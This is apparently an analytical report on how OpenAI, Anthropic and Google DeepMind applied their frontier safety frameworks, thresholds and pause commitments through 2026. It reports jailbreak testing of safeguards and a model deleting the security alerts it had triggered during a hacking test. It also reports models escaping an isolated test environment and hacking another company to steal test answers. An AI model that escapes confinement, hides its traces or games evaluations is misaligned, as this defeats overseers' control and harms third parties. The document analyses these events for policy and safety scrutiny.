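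OpenAI disclosed less about how it protected the model's weights from theft. In two short paragraphs on security, it listed access limits, monitoring and controls on outgoing data, but it did not specifically say that these measures met its framework's High standard. Outsiders therefore had much better evidence about its protection against misuse than against theft.

OpenAI had changed the standard that April, when it rewrote its framework. Safeguards now had to "sufficiently minimize" the remaining risk before release, in the judgement of OpenAI's leaders and safety advisers, rather than bring it down to a Medium rating.

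*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and called this kind of precaution essential. The praise is fair for this launch. But if the earlier models were on the verge of High, o3 may have needed the same safeguards in April. OpenAI finished the safeguards before the point at which it said its models reached High, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether they actually reached it then. The month after this launch, OpenAI also treated its next main reasoning model, a version of GPT-5, as High in biology.

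### OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon reach the High level in cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026, it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with the safeguards for that level.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, which cover professional hacking puzzles, finding flaws in real web applications, and complete attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for the High level, and no earlier model had passed them all. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of the simulated attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. In one case it found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the security alerts it had triggered, and completed the task. However, it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks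 run by the security company Irregular.

The safeguards resembled those for biology, with a two-stage monitor and bans for persistent misuse. They were looser in one respect, because security professionals need many of the same abilities as criminals. Logged-in users could use the advanced abilities by default, and only those who often used them for risky work had to verify their identity. OpenAI could also pass risky requests to a weaker model.

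Testers still got past the safeguards. In 1,375 hours of testing the monitor's reasoning stage, OpenAI's recruits found six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. OpenAI decided to launch anyway and fix them later. The AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. When it could try each prohibited request up to 200 times, it succeeded on about 78% of them.

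OpenAI argued that people who got past the filter would still face monitoring and bans, and that no single layer had to be perfect. This is a reasonable case for launching. But OpenAI had patched the universal attacks that the Institute reported on ChatGPT Agent, and this time it launched a High model with known universal attacks still unfixed. The framework required "sufficient" safeguards in both cases, and a company can apply that standard more loosely without changing the text.

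OpenAI then extended the High safeguards to more products. In March 2026, it called GPT-5.4 Thinking its first general-purpose model with High safeguards for cybersecurity. In May, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first model in its series that OpenAI treated as High in both fields.

### Did OpenAI meet its own terms?

The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a dispute about safeguards for internal use. OpenAI's framework appeared to require protection against misaligned behaviour whenever the company used a model rated High in cybersecurity internally on a large scale. A model good at hacking could, for instance, copy its own weights to another computer or sabotage research.

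*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of skipping these safeguards. If OpenAI did skip them, it might have broken California's SB 53, which by then required it to follow its published framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI defended itself by saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It published this clarification in the system card on launch day and promised to make future versions of the framework clearer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find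 them ambiguous.

OpenAI weakened its own defence in the same card. It wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It reported that the simulated attacks suggested improved autonomy over long tasks, and that US government testers had seen the model make progress over tens of hours. It also acknowledged that its internal monitoring would not adequately protect against the risks of internal use, because it checked the model's work only afterwards.

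OpenAI could therefore launch without delay only because it read the requirement narrowly. If the Midas Project's broader reading is right, OpenAI weakened its standard and broke its policy by changing the requirement without first amending the framework. If OpenAI had always meant the narrower version, it only wrote the rule badly. The timing favours the Midas Project's reading, because OpenAI announced its own just when the broader one would have applied, but the published evidence doesn't show what the drafters intended.

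The argument resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the test's answers. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. They had reportedly worked independently for days, which made it harder to argue that OpenAI's models lacked long-range autonomy.

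Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted several experts who thought the models had reached the Critical level. That level applies to a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. It also applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. OpenAI had promised to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

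Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading. But he conceded that the phrase about severity left room for dispute, since the flaws the models exploited might not have been serious enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached Critical, and promised a technical report after a review. In August it disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. This episode may count as a hold if the framework caused the pause. If the models had met the definition and OpenAI avoided applying it, it would be a case of restating a threshold.

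### Google DeepMind's early warnings

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its early warning threshold for cybersecurity but had not reached the Critical Capability Level, and that the company had sped up its work on safeguards in response. That August it reported a similar warning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer. It released that version to paying subscribers with safeguards against such misuse. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, also crossed the cybersecurity warning threshold but did not reach the critical level.

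A warning does not require the full safeguards, so these launches do not yet fit any of the four outcomes. The company used the warning to start work early, as intended under its framework, but the launches don't show what it would do if the work were late.

### Did the levels speed up work on safeguards?

Defenders' best evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 review of its RSP. Anthropic concluded that the policy had given it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards, and cited the classifiers it had built to comply with ASL-3. It also credited the policy with encouraging other companies to adopt similar frameworks, and noted that some had introduced classifiers for bioweapons.

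Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but it did so in a document that also listed the policy's failures, including that clear thresholds had not persuaded governments to act as it had hoped. The timing also supports the claim. Anthropic was planning ASL-3 filters in October 2024, when its models needed only ASL-2, and it decided to use them on its next leading model before it knew what that model could do. OpenAI likewise reported working on biological safeguards for more than a year before ChatGPT Agent, and on the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex for months.

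The safeguards also closely matched the dangers that the thresholds described. Anthropic's first classifiers covered biological weapons, which its threshold named, and left other kinds of harm to older methods. OpenAI introduced its High safeguards for cybersecurity when its models passed the tests for that field. If general caution or fear of bad publicity had driven the work, the match might have been less close.

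This evidence doesn't establish that the levels caused the safeguards. Models' growing ability could have prompted both the ratings and the safeguards, since a company has more reason to filter biology questions once its model answers them well. There is also no similar company without levels to compare against, because the leading developers all adopted them. Still, the levels probably led companies to add some safeguards sooner. Defenders can fairly claim this as a benefit even if the levels never halt anything, and critics can accept it without giving up their argument.

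### How demanding were the standards?

A company can launch on time because it worked hard to meet a standard or because it chose a standard to be sure of meeting it. The safeguards provide some evidence of which happened. They were substantial, and skilled testers often needed many hours to defeat them. But testers did defeat them, and neither company had specified how many successful attacks would stop a launch.

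Anthropic's standard required testers to attack the system but did not fix the hours of testing, the testers' access or a pass mark. According to a footnote, these depended on how well the company could monitor and repair its defences. That is a sensible reason for flexibility, but without a fixed pass mark, outsiders cannot say what result would have made Opus 4 fail.

Suppose testers attack a new filter for 1,000 hours and find three universal jailbreaks. A company that has set a limit of two jailbreaks has to fix the filter and test it again, even if that delays the launch. A company that promises only sufficient protection can decide that three is acceptable because it also bans suspicious users. That decision may be right, but the company could also have accepted six, because its promise sets no number.

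The dates of the crossings are equally uncertain. Both companies announced the higher level on the day they released the model, when the safeguards were ready, so measuring a halt from the announcement will always give zero. It would be more useful to measure from the date staff first found that they could not rule out the threshold to the date the safeguards passed their tests, but neither company published those dates. It is also not known whether anyone proposed postponing a launch, or what managers would have done if the filters had failed a month before the planned date.

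## What happened to Anthropic's pause commitment before the next level was reached?

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with public goals, regular risk reports, and two promises to delay that apply only in narrow circumstances. It had not yet found that any of its models needed ASL-4, so it is unknown whether Anthropic would have paused at the levels where safeguards were hardest to build.

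### From fixed tests to staff judgement

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic turned the levels into sets of safeguards and the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024. It also changed what would trigger a pause. Under Version 1.0 (2023), a model triggered the next level by passing tests chosen in advance. From October 2024, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using whatever tests they thought best. Anthropic explained that fixed tests can miss new dangers or give a warning much too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

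The company also dropped the sixfold buffer between a warning and the danger, because it did not think anyone could yet say how large the buffer should be. It allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

The later policy was stricter in one respect, because the company no longer benefited from unclear results. But a pause now depended on how the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged an argument, whereas in 2023 a test result would have started a pause almost automatically.

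As Williams and Freund point out, the same revision widened the exception for competition, replacing the 2023 exception for an extreme emergency with an "escape clause" about careless competitors. To use the clause, Anthropic would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

In March 2025, Anthropic added the threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two. The abilities that would call for ASL-4 were now clearer, but Anthropic also dropped its promise to define that level's tests in advance, which left it with no deadline for doing so. The only other change before the 2026 rewrite came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders.

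### Judging models near the next thresholds

By late 2025, Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models fell short of two thresholds: doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and raising a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model's scores had just reached the point where the company could no longer easily use them to rule out the researcher threshold. Anthropic therefore also surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. The company expected the model to have trouble staying on course for several weeks, investigating problems as a junior researcher would, and working with colleagues as one would. But it thought models with very good supporting software might not be far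 from the threshold.

The evidence on weapons was less reassuring. In a trial with experts, participants who used Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those who used earlier models, though the remaining errors would still have made their protocols fail. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that it had not ruled this out as clearly as it would have liked. The company also knew little about state weapons programmes, partly because governments restrict the information, so it could not easily tell what kind of help would make a difference to them.

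Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company now ruled out the researcher threshold mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer settle the question. One critic of these surveys objected that ruling out the threshold required only a majority of respondents to think the model could not do the job. The critic argued that if even a quarter had thought it could, that would have been strong evidence of a substantial chance that the model had crossed the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision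 to release the model under ASL-3 but thought the process for making such decisions was breaking down.

Anthropic treated its uncertainty about the two thresholds differently. For the researcher threshold, it already had the required security, and it promised to write the required case about misaligned models without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. A model at the weapons threshold would have needed ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had neither defined nor built. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-3 and promised to invest in better tests, safeguards and research on the threat.

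Critics would expect this pattern from a company that acts on doubt only when acting is easy. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could not rule out a threshold, the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. But the evidence also differed between the cases. The plans that people produced with Opus 4.5 still contained fatal errors, which is a substantive reason to think the model fell short. The pattern is therefore not enough to show that Anthropic's decisions depended on how easy it was to act.

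### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI describe an incentive not to declare a burdensome threshold. This incentive could give outsiders a misleading picture of the danger.

This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose five tests suggest that a model has crossed a threshold and three suggest that it has not. If crossing it requires a new document, staff will probably write one and move on. But if it requires a two-year halt, they will look much harder for flaws in the five tests, order new ones, and ask whether the threshold meant what it appeared to mean. Each step can be reasonable, but nobody would scrutinise the three reassuring tests as closely, so the errors would tend to favour continuing.

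Karnofsky thought the old requirements were damaging the company's assessment of risk in this way. He had watched Anthropic try to plan for ASL-4. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and the policy was generally understood to require protection against state hackers by then. He thought Anthropic could plausibly achieve this in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He did not think Anthropic should slow down like that on its own.

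Reducing the consequences of declaring that a model has crossed a threshold is one way to get more honest declarations. Anthropic has less to fear from making one if it can still continue afterward, but then the declaration no longer requires it to stop.

### What replaced the promise

For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says it will work towards the industry-wide standard but cannot commit to meeting it alone.

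The columns differ most at the automated R&D threshold. Version 3.0 defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, though Anthropic revised the definition later in the year. For the industry, Anthropic recommended a strong argument that neither the most capable states nor a company's own staff, including its chief executive, could use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. For itself, it planned research projects on security, central records of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour, and reports on the results. These measures are useful, but a company could complete all of them and still be unable to make the argument Anthropic recommends.

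Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The new policy also dropped the researcher threshold, and with it the duty to write a case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Opus 4.6 had been approaching this threshold, among others, that same month. Anthropic was already meeting the requirement voluntarily, so avoiding the work probably wasn't the reason for the change.

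To keep pressure on itself, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. In February 2026, it set a goal for January 2027 of finding ways past its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed this goal early, in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of paid outside attacks. The company had chosen the goal because it had a technical plan and moderate confidence of success. The Roadmap can therefore speed up work that Anthropic believes it can do, but goals chosen this way will rarely reveal that a model is too dangerous to continue with.

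Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models. The reports cover public models and any internal model that poses significant additional risk. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead largely because competitors' models already create much of the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only if a model has reached the automated R&D threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version of the report. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

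### When Anthropic still promises to delay

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two cases. Both involve only "highly capable" models, those at the automated R&D threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic also promises to try to match it, but not necessarily to delay while doing so.

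The conditions don't cover some likely situations. The table applies them to a hypothetical case in which Anthropic has a model that may be very dangerous and cannot yet make a strong argument that the model is safe.

| Situation | Does version 3.0 promise a delay? |
|---|---|
| The model is highly capable, and no competitor is close | Yes, until Anthropic can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
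| The model is highly capable, three competitors are close, and all three can show strong protections | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| The model is highly capable, three competitors are close, and one of them has weak protections | No |
| The model is highly capable, and Anthropic cannot tell how well its competitors are protected | No, unless it judges its evidence strong enough |
| The model could help create a new biological weapon but is not highly capable | No, though Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |

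Anthropic promises no delay in a close race with one careless competitor, the situation it was most worried about when it rewrote the policy. It does promise to delay when it is ahead, but a competitor can end that delay by catching up, an exception that RSP 1.0 did not have. Anthropic calls these commitments limited and admits it will often not know enough to tell whether they apply. Karnofsky thought their benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small, and saw them mainly as a signal of the company's intentions.

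After critics read the new policy as a refusal ever to pause alone, Anthropic clarified in April that it might do so in other cases. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider" pausing development or release to make its models safer. This leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. Since a company can pause without a policy, the clause matters mostly as a statement of attitude.

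### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. It had expected thresholds to be clear enough that reaching one would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its test results fell in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

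Its second reason was that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky was disappointed by this too, and thought the hopes of 2023 had rested on an unusual surge of political interest.

Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the higher standards alone. It cited a study of model security by the research organisation RAND, which describes five levels of protection against theft. The fifth is meant to stop the most capable state hackers when a theft is their top priority. RAND judged that level impossible at present and likely to require help from national security agencies. However, Version 3.0 recommends something close to the fourth level for the most dangerous models. The example therefore shows how hard the highest standards might be to meet, but not that every safeguard above ASL-3 was out of reach.

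The most important argument was about competition. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

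Karnofsky also expected a lone pause to backfire by making Anthropic look deluded and alarmist while helping its competitors raise money and recruit. He argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw. He did not rule out a lone pause in future, but he had very little confidence that anyone could specify in advance when it would be right. Williams and Freund saw more value in a lone pause because it would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and it might have prompted others to act. No leading developer had tried a long pause on these grounds, so both predictions were guesses.

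The argument from competition also assumes that the company that stays in the race remains more careful than the others. One critic replied to Karnofsky that a company's carefulness can change. A developer that responds to a careless competitor by moving just as fast has become less careful.

Critics also disputed the political argument. Williams and Freund reasoned that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it. Another of Karnofsky's readers cited the European Union's code of practice as evidence that regulators had gone further than his account suggested. Others thought that by describing a pause as unrealistic or undesirable, Anthropic's leaders had helped create the political climate they complained about. This last criticism seems fair to me, though a different message from one company might not have changed much.

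Anthropic wrote that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Yet its own plan for models that could help create new biological weapons goes little further than ASL-3, and an easy definition of ASL-4 might have required about the same. The difference is that Anthropic published the stricter standard alongside its plan and promised to report how far it falls short, so outsiders can see what it gave up.

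### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), made the fullest case that Anthropic broke its pause commitment. He accepted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and he preferred an open change to a silent breach later. But he argued that people had relied on the promise in deciding whether to work for or support Anthropic, and that breaking it would make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He suggested that Anthropic should now describe its plans as intentions rather than commitments.

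Much of Habryka's evidence concerns what employees told people. He reported that Anthropic staff had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to break it. Some had told him that the company aimed to withstand state hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, who he thought had been consistent throughout.

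Some Anthropic employees conceded part of the charge. Drake Thomas, who considered the new policy an improvement, wrote that RSP 1.0 and many of his colleagues had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also felt something like grief for the original idea of clear thresholds that would trigger definite safeguards or a halt. Sam Bowman wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026.

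The change could be defended on the grounds that the exception for competition had made the promise conditional since October 2024. Mowshowitz answered that the exception read like an emergency measure, for cases where Anthropic would add little danger by following a careless competitor. He is right that the new policy gives Anthropic much more freedom, because it allows the company to cross a threshold first. Anthropic did not violate the policy, since it made the amendment before any model triggered the pause, but it withdrew what many people had reasonably taken as a promise.

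Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the company should stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wanted people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise at all.

In comments to TIME, relayed in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on open reporting but saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold that requires a halt creates such a moment, because somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed it and explain the decision. Risk Reports give outsiders more information, but a reader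 could follow a slow increase in danger through several of them without finding an obvious point at which to object.

### Ladders or lone promises?

Critics of graduated safety levels had expected companies to meet the lower levels and weaken the higher ones, and Anthropic did roughly that. It found ASL-3 feasible at reasonable cost, then removed its pause commitment for higher levels when it judged that meeting them would require a long halt.

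The timing suggests that planning drove the change more than any particular model did. Thomas recalled that staff could read early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite that February, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic was therefore reconsidering the higher safety levels while it was finishing the safeguards for ASL-3.

But most of Anthropic's reasons would apply equally to a policy with no levels. If the company had instead published a single red line in 2023, a promise never to train a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, its competitors would still have been close behind in 2026, and governments would still have done little. Staff would still have struggled to tell whether a model had crossed the line, and the board could still have amended the promise. The company would probably have had a stronger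 incentive not to declare a crossing, since doing so would have ended the work instead of making it slow and expensive.

There is a rough precedent from before the RSP existed, when many people understood that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning that it would not release models more capable than anyone else's. Ruben Bloom, a critic of the company, recalled employees telling him so in 2022 to justify working there. This limit had no levels or list of safeguards, and it did not last. By April 2026, Mowshowitz considered Claude models to be clearly the most advanced. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic does not seem to have published the rule in a form that anyone could hold it to, and a written red line might have been harder to abandon.

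A red line would also have avoided two weaknesses of graduated levels. Anthropic could promise ASL-4 safeguards in 2023 without knowing what they would require, because it had not defined them. It learned how demanding they were only when it tried to plan for them, and then withdrew the promise. With a red line, it is easier to see from the start what a company would give up by stopping permanently. There are also no nearly finished safeguards to wait for, so the company cannot treat the decision as a question of scheduling.

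The same clarity would have made a red line harder to adopt. Hubinger argued in 2023 that companies agree more readily to conditions on models they have not built. Graduated levels make agreement easier still, because they let a company continue once it meets the conditions. A company that expected to profit from very capable models might never have promised not to build them. If so, the realistic alternative to Anthropic's graduated levels was no commitment, and the levels at least led to the ASL-3 safeguards.

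Tying a red line to something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, would make a breach easier to detect, but the pressure to amend the line would remain. Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms can get more capability from the same amount. A developer that reached the limit with a model it believed harmless would have a reasonable argument for raising it.

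The episode is therefore stronger evidence against unilateral promises to pause than against graduated levels. Anthropic cares about safety and had staked part of its reputation on the pause clause, but it withdrew the clause when it expected a pause to be long and its competitors to continue. Anthropic had also left the hardest requirements of its levels undefined, which contributed to the outcome, but removing the levels would not have removed the competition or the board's power to amend the policy. Separating the two explanations would require observing graduated levels that a government enforced on every developer. Anthropic recommends something close to this, with outside bodies deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

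Anthropic could still pause after it removed the general promise to do so from its policy. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it later paused for an extended period at significant cost. In November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reported.

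## What followed when Anthropic said its automated research threshold was met?

On 10 November 2026, twenty days before it announced a delay in training, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated R&D threshold, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI development. It did not announce a halt then, and its policy did not call for one. The February rewrite had removed the general promise to pause, leaving mostly reporting, outside review, and security and monitoring work that Anthropic had planned anyway.

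### Two ways to meet the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, describes AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic is concerned with fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons, robotics and AI itself. For now it assesses only AI research, which probably suits its models best and is easier to measure.

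The threshold can be met in either of two ways. The first is that models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

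Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training normally uses three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain is about 81-fold, because the second year's ninefold gain multiplies the first (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3).

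Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a rough estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). On Cotra's assumptions, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, progress grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate of progress therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra raised the estimate to about ten, with wide uncertainty. If that is roughly right, a company that meets the threshold by pace already depends on AI for most of its research effort, even if it could not yet replace its staff.

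### Two changes to the definition

Anthropic changed its February definition of the threshold in April and again in July. It described the April policy revision as mostly clarification, but acknowledged making some substantive changes to the threshold to better reflect its original intent.

Under the July change, AI tools that only keep progress from slowing do not meet the threshold. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year and would now have slowed to threefold because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. A ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, so the tools have doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without them, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that a steady rate could be a strong reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic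 recursive self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize."

The reasoning is sound if the only worry is runaway acceleration. But staff in the example would rely on AI as heavily as staff at a company whose progress had doubled, and might find it just as hard to understand and check the work, a danger the July wording leaves out.

Critics could call the July edit a restated threshold, because it excluded a case that might otherwise have counted and took effect a week before the date on which METR later thought a crossing plausible. I think the edit is weak evidence for that criticism, because Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, even under the narrower wording, and did so based on expected progress without waiting for a model that had clearly crossed it.

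### Just below two

The August 2026 Risk Report was the first test of the new wording. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

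METR read the private version of the report and published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an "early warning threshold". Using the report's figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the researchers concerned, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

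In the policy's example, a ninefold yearly gain is the normal pace, and an 81-fold gain meets the threshold. An acceleration of 1.97 would produce a gain of about 76-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 76-fold from 81-fold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems a fair criticism. The public wording was accurate but hid how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold, and a company that judges its own threshold can mislead outsiders in this way.

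### What METR found inside Anthropic

The review was part of a larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

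Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In the policy's example, that range corresponds to yearly gains from about 17-fold to 729-fold. METR's best guess falls on the threshold, but its uncertainty extends far to either side.

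The main public evidence is a composite score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's models had also improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase.

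The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a good deal a year earlier. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra noted that this was close to the estimate of ten, but METR gave this little weight because staff had voted with emoji in a chat channel.

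METR did not find that AI was improving itself without people. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported early signs that they might soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

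Readers cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

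Even so, the investigation revealed more than outsiders could have learned from public releases, because METR had the scores of unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the data from public models alone could still be explained as a single jump, with no lasting change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) A company can therefore cross a threshold based on the pace of research well before outsiders have reason to suspect it.

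### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic made the declaration in the documents for its share offering. Zinner's comparison of the versions shows that in the original filing of 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not yet designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

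On 10 November, Anthropic removed the sentence about current models and wrote that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. It did not specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

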